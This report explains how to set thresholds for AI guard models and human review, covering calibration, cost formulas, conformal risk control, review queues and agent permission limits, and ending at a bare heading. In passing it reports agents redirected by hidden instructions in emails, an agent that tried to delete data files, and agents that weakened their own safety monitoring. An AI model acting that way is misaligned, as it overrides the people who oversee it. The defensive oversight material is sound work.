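### Which check would have caught Air Canada's error

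Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt by offering the airline's bereavement fare to customers who "have already travelled". In its reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the page that ruled this out. Moffatt booked two flights for $1,630.36 in total and applied for the fare six days after the first booking. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

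The Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A company that attaches a source to every answer therefore can't assume that the link will protect it if the answer is wrong.

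A grounding check that used the linked page as its source should have caught the error, because the reply directly contradicted the page. A logic check would also have caught it if its rules had included a variable for whether the passenger had already travelled. A judge would have needed the page too, since the reply doesn't look wrong on its own.

Semantic entropy would have been the worst choice. If the chatbot was scripted, it would have given the same answer every time, so the entropy would have been 0 and the error wouldn't have been flagged. In that case Air Canada wouldn't have needed to check live replies, because an employee could have compared the script with the page once, before the chatbot went live.

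## At what score should a check release, block or send to a person?

Many checks return a score between 0 and 1, and the organisation decides what happens at each score. The retailer could set one threshold and block every reply that scores above it. It could also set two thresholds, releasing replies below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one, and sending those in between, the review band, to staff. To choose well, it needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of a violation.

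### Where the score comes from

OpenGuardrails is an open-source platform with its own guard model, which starts each verdict with the word "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model picks a word, it gives each candidate a number called a logit. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn the logits of these two words into a score. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *v* the logit for "safe", the score is

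exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*v*)).

Logits of 1 and 3, for example, give a score of 0.12. The platform flags the text if the score reaches the threshold, which administrators can change for each request. They can also choose low, medium or high sensitivity.

The names of these settings are easy to misread. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example values for "low", "medium" and "high", but also explain that higher sensitivity means acting on weaker signals, which requires a lower threshold, so the names in the example must describe the threshold. An administrator who enters 0.7 to get high sensitivity would get low sensitivity, so it helps to test the check on a few borderline replies before relying on it.

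Other products offer only a few levels. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the service rates its confidence that a text is hateful, insulting or violent as none, low, medium or high, and customers set a filter strength for each category. These levels are simple to configure but too coarse for a threshold such as 1%.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often violations occur, so that 12% of replies scoring 0.12 break the rule. Without calibration, a higher score may still mean a riskier reply, but the retailer can't use the score as a probability.

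Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a guard's confidence matches its accuracy. Testers sort verdicts into groups by the guard's confidence, then measure the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. A group with 95% average confidence and 80% correct verdicts has a gap of 15 points. Testers then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

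Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, and the models did badly on this measure. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for replies, and anything above 10% usually counts as poor. Most models were overconfident. The first Llama Guard's error ranged from 9% on one dataset to 68% on another. Llama Guard 2 had an error of 6% on one assistant's replies to attacks and 39% on another's, so the retailer could worsen its guard's calibration just by changing the assistant's model.

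The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a number fitted to labelled cases. Dividing by 2 turns an overconfident 0.99 into 0.91. The scores stay in the same order, so the guard gets no better at separating good replies from bad ones. Liu and colleagues fitted the number on one dataset and used it on the others, with mixed results. Average error on replies fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for Llama Guard but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, the best model for replies.

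Newer guards can do much better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guard that returns a score without writing anything, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A guard that wrote out its reasoning first put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, probably because the written reasoning almost determines the verdict. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. If the retailer uses a reasoning model to apply R1, it may get good verdicts but no score that it can adjust.

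A well-calibrated guard's scores can be too high for the retailer if violations were more common in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose half of the cases in that data were violations, compared with 1 in 100 of the retailer's replies. A score of 0.5 means even odds of a violation in the calibration data, but the odds are 99 times lower at the retailer, so the probability there is only 1%. This assumes that violations and good replies each look much the same in both places.

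To check this, the retailer can group its drafts by score and have staff read 1,000 drafts from a group. If ten of them break the rule, a draft with a score in that range has about a 1% chance of breaking it. Reading 1,000 drafts costs $500 at a minute per draft, so the retailer should start with the groups whose scores are closest to its likely thresholds.

A guard can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, as it would be at the retailer if it gave every reply a score of 0.01. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares models that decide when an assistant should offer help, and the model that ranked cases best was also the worst calibrated. Ranking matters more in that situation, because the retailer can correct poor calibration with labelled cases but would need a better guard to improve a poor ranking.

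### A price for each mistake

Suppose releasing a violation costs the retailer *L* = $500, which includes the refund, the complaint and the chance of losing the customer. Blocking a good reply costs *B* = $5, mostly because some customers will phone instead. Both are extra costs compared with the right decision, so releasing a good reply or blocking a violation costs nothing.

If *p* is the probability that a reply breaks the rule, releasing it costs *pL* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when

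*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B* / (*L* + *B*).

With the retailer's figures, the threshold is 5/505, or about 1%. The retailer should block a reply with a 98% chance of being fine, because a wrong release costs 100 times as much as a wrong block.

The formula can also be used to calculate the cost of releasing a violation that a threshold implies. An organisation that accepts a default threshold has accepted such a cost, even if nobody has discussed it. If scores are calibrated and *B* is $5, a threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if releasing a violation also costs $5. A threshold of 0.7 implies a cost of about $2, which is hard to defend for almost any rule worth checking. However, if the guard's scores assume that half of all replies are violations, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1% at the retailer and implies a cost of $495, so the default could be about right, but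 only by luck.

### Adding a perfect reviewer

Now suppose the retailer can send a reply for review by an employee who never makes a mistake. The employee has to open the order record and sometimes correct the reply, so each review takes four minutes and, at $30 an hour, costs *R* = $2. Releasing is cheaper than reviewing when *pL* < *R*, so the lower threshold is *R*/*L*, or 0.4%. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − *p*)*B* < *R*, so the upper threshold is 1 − *R*/*B*, or 60%. The employee reviews replies for which *p* is between the two thresholds.

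The upper threshold doesn't depend on *L*, because neither blocking nor a perfect review lets a violation through. At this end of the band, a review is useful only for releasing good replies that would otherwise be blocked. At 60%, a review has a 40% chance of saving $5, so it saves $2 on average, which equals its cost. Above 60%, it saves less than it costs.

If a review costs more than $4.95, there is no band of scores worth sending to a person. At the 1% threshold, releasing and blocking both cost $4.95 on average, and at every other probability one of them costs less than that.

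The reject option, which lets a classifier decline to decide, goes back to Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for pattern recognition systems. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for two classes that assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of *c* to declining. The classifier declines when the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, so if *c* is 0.2, it declines between 20% and 80%. The retailer's formulas give the same result if *L* and *B* are both 1.

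Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Such errors matter a great deal to the retailer because its lower threshold is close to zero. If replies with a score of 0.004 really break the retailer's rule 2% of the time, each release costs $10 on average instead of the expected $2.

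A symmetrical band would suit the retailer badly. When Na's guard referred the half of its cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. That is a good result if both kinds of error cost the same. But a reply with a 5% chance of a violation would count as a confident pass, and releasing it would cost the retailer $25 on average. Reviewing half of the retailer's replies would also cost $100,000 a month.

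Some products let users adjust only one of the two thresholds. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that lets an agent's action go ahead, asks the user or refuses. Its three settings, "autonomous", "balanced" and "conservative", move only the threshold between going ahead and asking. At all three settings, the guard refuses 92.7% of the actions it should refuse.

### Reviewers who miss violations

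Suppose instead that the employee catches only 70% of violations but still blocks no good replies. A review now costs $2 plus the expected loss from missed violations, which is 0.3 × *p* × $500, or $150*p*. The table compares the average cost of each option.

| Probability of a violation | Release | Block | Perfect review | Review that catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.00 | $4.99 | $2.00 | $2.30 |
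| 1% | $5.00 | $4.95 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 10% | $50.00 | $4.50 | $2.00 | $17.00 |
| 70% | $350.00 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $107.00 |

At 10%, sending the reply to this employee costs almost four times as much as blocking it, because the employee might approve a good reply worth $5 but might also release a violation that costs $500.

If *c* is now the share of violations the reviewer catches, the lower threshold is *R*/(*cL*) and the upper one is (*B* − *R*)/(*B* + (1 − *c*)*L*). When *c* is 70%, the review band runs from about 0.6% to 1.9%. The lower threshold rises a little because each review prevents less harm, and the upper one falls sharply because the reviewer misses some violations.

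| Violations the reviewer catches | Review band |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% to 60% |
| 99% | 0.4% to 30% |
| 90% | 0.4% to 5.5% |
| 70% | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| 40% | None |

If the reviewer misses just 1 violation in 100, the upper threshold halves. With these costs, the software should block the most suspicious outputs, which many organisations would send to people, and an ordinary reviewer is more useful for the mildly suspicious ones. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of violations at every score. If high-scoring violations are the most obvious, the upper threshold should be higher. The retailer therefore has to measure how well its own reviewers do, preferably at several scores.

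Wang and Li offer one adjustable threshold instead of a middle category, which they argue increases the cost of human review. Qwen3Guard, a rival guard model, has such a category for "controversial" texts, and users can treat all of these as safe or all as unsafe. At the retailer, a single threshold would be the better design unless reviewers caught more than 40% of violations, in which case having them check at least some replies would save money.

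### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

The cost rule requires prices and calibrated scores. If the retailer has only a limit on errors, derived from its risk appetite, it can use conformal risk control. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which sets a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new case below a chosen level. It works with any score, calibrated or not.

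In the simplest version, the loss is 1 if the check releases a violation and 0 otherwise. Staff label *n* drafts, including some that the current check would block. For each possible threshold, the retailer counts the misses *m*, and then chooses the highest threshold at which

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the limit. If the limit is 1%, 999 labelled cases allow 9 misses, because 10/1,000 is 1%. With 99 cases the method allows none, because the extra 1 already uses up the limit. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies and the check has to block everything.

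The extra 1 stands for the next draft, which nobody has labelled yet, so the method counts it as a miss to be safe. If the retailer knew all *n* + 1 labels, it would choose a threshold under which at most 1% of those drafts were misses. Counting the new draft as a miss makes the actual threshold at least as strict. The new draft is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its chance of being a miss is at most 1%.

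The retailer's own limit of 1 in 1,000 is ten times stricter, so the guard can miss no violations in a sample of 999 drafts and at most four in a sample of 4,999. The larger sample would contain about 50 violations, of which the guard would have to catch at least 46. Labelling all 4,999 drafts costs about $2,500. This limit applies to all the drafts the guard checks, so it is slightly easier to meet than a limit on the replies customers receive.

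Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any loss with a known maximum, not just 0 or 1, as long as a stricter threshold never increases it. The retailer could count a wrongly promised refund as 1 for a $2,000 sofa and 0.01 for a $20 toaster. This would correct its current tolerance, under which the two mistakes count equally.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of labelled cases the retailer might have drawn, so an unusually easy set can produce a threshold that is too loose. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this with a stronger guarantee, under which the threshold meets the limit for, say, 95% of the possible sets. They suggest the stronger guarantee when a single violation would have severe consequences and there are enough labelled cases. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the stronger guarantee allows four misses instead of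 nine, using an exact test at 95% confidence.

### Uses with language models

Schirmer and colleagues used the method to limit false alarms. In one test, they applied it to Llama Guard's scores on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. On another dataset, with a guard trained specifically for that task, it caught nearly all of them. The method can keep one kind of error within a limit, but the rate of the other kind then depends on how good the score is.

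*CORA* (2026) applies the method to an agent that operates a phone, and claims that on average no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions will be harmful. But in its formula, the 1% is a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the check stops. If the check stopped half the proposed actions, up to 2% of those that went ahead could be harmful.

Some error limits can be met only by withholding many outputs. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), a system must withhold at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of its outputs, where *μ* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and *α* is the largest share of released outputs that may be wrong. One model that picked out names in news text had an error rate of 24%, so a limit of 10% meant withholding at least 15.6% of its answers. At the retailer, *μ* is 1% and *α* is 0.1%, so even a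 perfect guard would have to withhold about 900 of the 100,000 drafts. This quick calculation can show that a limit is unrealistic before anyone pays for labels.

Many guards return no score. Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't supply word probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them, according to *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026). With no threshold to move, the team changes the guard's instructions. It writes many versions, tests them on labelled attacks, and keeps those whose miss rate is below the limit with high confidence. It then picks the one that lets the most harmless messages through. In tests on four datasets, the chosen instructions' miss rates consistently stayed within the limit on new cases.

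Testing many versions requires more labelled examples, because one version may pass by luck. To show with 95% confidence that one set of instructions misses less than 1% of attacks, a team must test it on 299 attacks with no misses. If the team tests ten versions and wants the same overall confidence, it needs 528 attacks.

### When future cases differ

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling past ones. Technically, the labelled cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have come in any order. After Christmas, when many people return presents late, the retailer's assistant will get more requests outside the 30-day window, and a threshold set in October may be too loose.

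Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and tested them on another whose base error rate was above the allowed limit. They failed to keep errors within the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't prevent this in any version tested.

Attackers can also change their methods. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied agents that read emails and web pages containing hidden instructions. Their check looked for text the agent had copied from these sources. When the attackers' exact text no longer appeared, a fixed threshold let them change an average of 4.8% of all destinations, such as email recipients and payment accounts, and 60% in the worst case. The limit was 2%. After the researchers recalibrated on the new attacks, their method met the limit again, but only by changing or blocking 84% of the legitimate values, because recalibration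 can't repair a score that no longer separates good values from bad ones.

A new guard model needs a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* compared six models and found that the threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold among them. One model's F1 fell 28 points when it ran at another model's threshold. The retailer should therefore never update the guard or its threshold without retesting the other.

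### One threshold for every rule

A single limit on the violation rate across all rules can hide a serious failure in a rule that rarely applies. Rahman and colleagues show this with the values an agent enters when it uses a tool, such as the recipient and text of an email. An outsider's message may reasonably influence the text but should never change the recipient. Values that determine where something goes made up about 12% of the total. If all the violations were among these values, a 1% limit across all values would allow violations in about 8% of them.

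This also happened in a test with an overall limit of 10%. A single threshold kept violations to 2.9% of all values but let through every attack on the destination.

Rahman and colleagues give each kind of value its own limit and threshold. Across six models, their method kept destination violations between 0% and 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. But when the system rejected every suspicious call, agents completed only 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 27.4% under a single threshold and 35.1% with no defence. Replacing the suspicious value with a trusted one raised task completion to 25.2%, so the response to a flag can matter as much as the threshold.

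Separate limits also need enough examples of each kind. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in the labelled data, but a limit of 1% requires 99 cases. The team had to combine them with destinations and commands, so the guarantee covered only the combined group.

The retailer has the same problem with R2, its rule on wrongful refusals. About 10,000 of its monthly replies are refusals, and it accepts at most 25 wrongful ones, or 0.25%. Its general limit allows 100 wrong replies a month. If all of these were refusals, 1% of refusals would be wrong, four times R2's limit. A separate threshold for R2 needs at least 399 labelled refusals with no misses.

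Differences in cost are another reason for separate thresholds. If a false promise costs only the refund, the single threshold is 5.9% for an $80 kettle but 0.25% for a $2,000 sofa. The retailer's software can set the threshold automatically from the price of each order. For wrongful refusals, *L* has to include the customer's loss, or the check would release almost every refusal.

### Harms that resist a price

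The cost formula compares averages, so it gives the same result for many small losses as for one ruinous loss with the same total. A score that multiplies frequency by cost has the same problem. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose that under one rule 1,000 wrong replies a month cost $500 each, while under another a single reply costs $500,000 and the rest cost nothing. The average loss over the worst 100 of the retailer's 100,000 replies is $500 under the first rule and $5,000 under the second. The method needs examples, though, and a sample of 5,000 drafts has only about a 5% chance of containing the $500,000 reply. For losses that rare, the retailer still needs its fixed limits on what the assistant can do.

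Other harms, such as insults or injuries, are common enough to measure but hard to express in dollars. The retailer can try several dollar values for a harm and see whether its decision changes. If a reply has a 20% chance of being insulting, blocking it is cheaper whenever an insult is valued at more than $20, so the retailer doesn't need an exact figure.

This doesn't work for a reply that tells a customer a kettle is safe when it gives electric shocks. If the retailer priced that mistake at $50,000, the threshold would be 0.01%, and at $5 million it would be 0.0001%. The retailer couldn't label enough drafts to know which of those probabilities a score represents. Its code already sends every report of a dangerous product to staff, whatever the score, and should keep doing so.

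## Which outputs and actions should wait for a person?

Staff at the retailer already get every report of a dangerous product and every refund request above $100, and they may also get the replies in the review band. For most other replies, a person can look later or not at all. How much harm people can prevent depends on when they see a case and what they can change.

### Four ways to involve a person

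With approval before release, nothing takes effect until a person decides. With escalation, a person sees a case only if a check flags it or the customer asks for a person. Staff can also read a sample of the replies that customers have already received. A supervisor who can stop the system can watch totals, such as refunds per hour, without judging individual cases.

| Form | What it can prevent | What still gets through |
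|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Any error the reviewer notices | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Escalation of flagged cases | Errors that the check flags and the reviewer confirms | The check's misses, 100 a month at the retailer |
| Review of a sample afterwards | Repeats of an error | Every error made before staff find the cause |
| Supervision with power to stop | Further harm from a fault that shows up in the totals | Harm done before the stop, and errors too rare to change the totals |

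The value of a sample depends on when staff read it. Suppose last year's refund policy gets back into the retailer's files and causes 50 wrong replies a day. Staff read one reply in 20. If they read each day's sample that day, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong reply on the first day. If they wait until the end of the month, the reading takes the same 83 hours, but 1,500 customers will already have received wrong answers. A late discovery helps only future customers unless staff also contact the earlier ones to correct what the system told them, a step the Association of Banks in Singapore recommends including in escalation procedures.

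"Human in the loop" can mean several of these arrangements. The Singapore banks use it for approval, sampling and reading every output after the fact. The Financial Stability Board's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reserves the term for human approval of every decision the AI makes. A buyer whose supplier promises a human in the loop should therefore ask whether that person acts before or after the output takes effect.

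The draft lists five other forms of oversight. With a "human on the loop", people step in periodically or when necessary, for example when a customer using a chatbot sounds frustrated. A "human in command" decides how much autonomy a system gets. With "AI in the loop", software does much of the monitoring and people respond to its alerts. A "kill switch" halts a system or gradually hands its work back to people, and "contestability" lets customers appeal.

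The Singapore banks have good reason to distinguish between directing a user to a form and approving a reimbursement. A customer who gets the wrong form will usually notice and ask again, but one who gets too much money has little reason to report it. The banks' definition would allow a person to check each reimbursement after the payment, but if the retailer can't easily get the money back, only a check beforehand prevents the loss. The contrast is weaker when a claim has a deadline, because a customer who fills in the wrong form may miss it.

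### Handing a case to a person

On a Friday evening, 29 days after delivery, a customer asks for a refund on a $150 coffee machine. The amount is above $100, so the payment software stops the refund and opens a case for staff. This trigger is in ordinary code, so the assistant can't bypass approval. A flagged reply, a missing delivery date or a request to speak to a person would also open a case.

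The customer gets a fixed message, since one written by the model might include a promise of the refund: "A colleague has to check this request and will answer by 6 p.m. on Monday. We've recorded that you asked today, so the wait won't count against your 30 days." Without the message's second sentence, the retailer's delay could turn a valid request into a late one, because Monday is day 32. The software attaches a day count to the reply, and that count also has to stop at the date of the request. Otherwise, the guard model will flag the reviewer's approval as a breach of R1.

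The reviewer sees the customer's message, the assistant's draft, the proposed payment and the reason for the handover. The same screen shows the order record, earlier refunds on the order and the relevant part of the refund policy. If reviewers had to look these up, each case would take about four minutes instead of three, adding 48 hours a month across 2,880 cases.

Besides approving or rejecting, reviewers should be able to edit the reply, change the amount, ask the customer a question or pass the case to a senior colleague. If they could only approve or reject, they would have to reject a correct refund because the message gave the wrong payment date. Each approval should cover one order, one amount and one card, so that the payment software requires a new approval if the assistant changes any of them.

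The Financial Stability Board considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A retailer that pays its reviewers by the case gives them an incentive to approve cases without reading them. In its draft, the Board suggests performance measures that reward good decisions instead.

The time limit should depend on the harm that waiting does. A customer can wait until Monday for $150, but not for advice about a kettle that gives electric shocks. For the kettle, the software should immediately put the case at the top of the queue and send the customer a fixed message to unplug it.

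If nobody answers by Monday evening, the software should pass the case to a supervisor and give the customer a new time for an answer. If it paid automatically, anyone could avoid the approval by waiting for a busy weekend. If it refused automatically, the customer would lose a refund just because the retailer was short of staff. For flagged replies, the software should by default withhold the draft and send a holding message. About 31% of flagged replies break a rule, so at the earlier costs of $500 for releasing a violation and $5 for blocking a good reply, releasing a flagged reply unread costs $156 on average and blocking it costs about $3.

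Last, the software records the case. *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the draft by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, recommends recording the inputs, retrieved texts, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, since an annex to the draft warns that it may not reflect the steps the model took. The retailer should also record the version of the rule, the reviewer's name and any edits. Staff can then see which rules reviewers overturn most often and use some of those cases as new examples for the guard model.

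### When the queue outgrows the staff

Reviewing all 2,880 flagged replies at three minutes each would take staff 144 hours a month and cost $4,320 at $30 an hour. Automatically blocking the highest-scoring replies would reduce the time and cost.

In a 30-day month, 2,880 replies come to 96 a day, or 4.8 hours of work. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on them can handle 120, so one person on duty seems to be enough. But flagged replies arrive unevenly, and some take much longer than others. Under a standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is

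*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. At 96 replies a day, *u* is 80% and the average wait is 12 minutes. At 114 a day, *u* is 95% and the wait is 57 minutes. An increase of 19% in the work makes the wait almost five times as long, even though the reviewer can still keep up.

The reviewer can check 120 flagged replies a day, and the queue grows when more arrive. Suppose 144 arrive each day for the ten days after Christmas. The backlog grows by 24 a day and reaches 240, or two days of work. When the number falls back to 96 a day, the reviewer can clear only 24 old cases a day, so catching up takes another ten days. In practice it may take longer, because customers who are waiting write again.

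A manager can shorten the queue by raising the guard model's threshold, but this increases misses, and the retailer is already at its limit for misses. Telling reviewers to hurry risks approval fatigue, in which people approve cases with little thought. Improving the guard model would be better. Halving its false alarm rate would reduce the replies staff must review from 2,880 to 1,890, which would take about 95 hours. Until then, the retailer can bring in a second reviewer after Christmas, or have the assistant stop answering refund questions when the wait passes a set limit.

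If staff always take the oldest case first, a report of an electric shock may wait behind 200 questions about toasters. The software should queue reports of dangerous products first, then cases close to their promised deadline.

### Learning to defer

A review band sends a case to a person because the guard model's score is uncertain, but the person may be no better at judging it. Learning to defer trains a system to send each case to the model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right. The training data are past cases with the model's decision, the person's decision and the correct answer. In the simplest version, the system sends a new case to a person if the person's estimated chance of being right exceeds the model's by enough to justify the person's time.

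Suppose the guard model gives the same score to two kinds of reply. On replies to sarcastic customers, the guard is right 60% of the time and staff 95%. On replies that involve a long warranty table, the guard is right 80% of the time and staff only 75%. A review band that included that score would send both kinds to staff, while a system that had learned to defer would send staff only the replies to sarcastic customers.

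The method has produced good results in medicine. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that uses an AI model's score to decide whether to accept the model's reading of a scan or leave the scan to clinicians. The study tested CoDoC on past cases from breast cancer screening in the UK, where two people usually read each scan and further readers settle disagreements. Compared with that arrangement, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms with the same rate of misses, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

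The retailer would find this harder to copy because it has only its reviewers' opinions to go on, whereas in screening later tests can show who was right. It would need careful second readings of a few hundred cases, including some that the guard model didn't flag. It would also have to repeat these readings when its staff changed, since new reviewers may be good at different things.

### Actions by agents

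An agent may take many small steps for each customer. If the retailer's assistant makes six tool calls for each of 10,000 refund requests a month, and a person spends 30 seconds approving each call, the approvals take 500 hours a month. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the June draft's advice as shaped by what human review can achieve at scale.

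Many companies have so far avoided this question by limiting what their AI agents do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey of 500 companies by the IT firm Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

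The retailer can decide which actions should wait for a person by asking how much money is at stake, how many people the action would affect and whether the retailer could undo it.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Value | Reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Nothing to undo | None | One customer | Automatic |
| Refund up to $100 to the original card | Rarely | Small | One customer | Automatic, within daily limits |
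| Refund more than $100 | Rarely | Larger | One customer | One person approves |
| Send a refund to a different account | Rarely | Up to the price of the order | One customer | One person approves |
| Email a voucher to all customers | No, once customers rely on it | Voucher times number of customers | Everyone | Two people approve |
| Edit the refund policy or payment limits | Yes, but not the refunds made in the meantime | Unlimited | Everyone | The agent has no access |

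A small payment can become expensive when it goes to many people. A $10 voucher is well below the assistant's payment limit, but sending one to each of 50,000 customers could cost $500,000. Any action that isn't on the list should wait for approval, because nobody has yet considered what it could do.

### Limits outside the agent

The limits have to be set in the payment software and the access controls, because an agent can misread an instruction such as "never refund more than $100" or follow a hidden instruction that contradicts it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Access controls make such an attempt fail if the agent doesn't have permission to delete files.

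The retailer's assistant needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests measuring an agent's exposure by the maximum value and speed of its transactions and by how long people need to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. If the assistant can make 60 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, and nobody looks for 12 hours overnight, a fault could cost $72,000. If it normally pays out $3,000 a day, a daily cap of $5,000 would leave room for busy days and limit the overnight loss to that amount.

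Permissions limit what the agent can access and do. The retailer's assistant needs to read the current customer's order and request a refund to the original card, but not to see other customers' orders or change an address. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI, quoted in Business Standard, recommends narrowing the scope of each agent instead of giving one agent full access, and treats a kill switch as the last line of defence. A cap will usually take effect sooner than a person who has to notice the fault and press a switch.

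The agent must not be able to change its own limits, logs or monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

The retailer can test these limits directly. The insurance company's response includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The controls it lists are a set of approved tools, limits on rate or value, and records of every call, with human approval only as a supplement. A tester could have the retailer's agent request a refund of $101, a payment to a stranger's card and a 61st refund within an hour. The payment software should block all three, whatever reasons the agent gives.

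### What the Financial Stability Board proposed

The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published draft guidance on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The guidance is voluntary. When it announced the draft, the Financial Stability Board (2026) strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to consult the draft's 12 practices, but did not intend them as an international standard.

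For agents that handle money, the draft suggests having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value and keeping an audit trail of every transaction. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment. If the retailer applied this to every refund, its agent could no longer immediately pay refunds of up to $100. The draft also advises firms to define which actions are prohibited and which need approval, to give each agent its own identifier, and to limit each agent's contact with other systems until the firm is confident that the agent can use them safely.

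The global financial watchdog's final guidance calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). The watchdog also dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that they don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a new employee told to "clear the refund queue" would probably know not to approve everything in it, but an agent might not.

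*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than approvals. The two are compatible, since the draft holds institutions and individuals accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. But accountability works mainly by making people careful in advance. It won't stop a particular payment overnight, so the retailer still needs its caps and approvals.

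The draft leaves each firm to choose the value above which a person must approve a payment. The retailer can estimate this threshold by dividing the cost of a review by the share of refunds that the assistant gets wrong. A three-minute review costs $1.50. If 1% of the assistant's refunds are wrong, and each wrong one costs its full amount, reviews are worth their cost for refunds above $150. At an error rate of 0.5%, the threshold would be $300, but the board's limit of $200 would still apply. The retailer's current threshold of $100 makes sense if the assistant is wrong 1.5% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every wrong refund. If the reviewer missed some, the thresholds would be higher.

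## Do human reviewers catch what the automatic checks miss?

The 100 violations that the guard model misses never enter the review queue. Staff find about five of them a month in the random sample, after customers have read them. The guard model flags the other 900, and the retailer stays within its limit of 1 wrong reply in 1,000 only if staff recognise them all. If staff approve one in ten of these by mistake, another 90 wrong replies reach customers, bringing the total to 190, nearly twice the limit.

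Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount the evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to miss problems that a system didn't flag and to follow its wrong advice. One of the retailer's employees might skim a reply in the sample because the guard model passed it, or approve a wrongful refusal because the assistant's explanation sounds right. Approval fatigue builds up as people keep having to click "approve", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

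*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research that attributes over-reliance to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about. Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make wrong advice more believable.

### Approving an agent's requests

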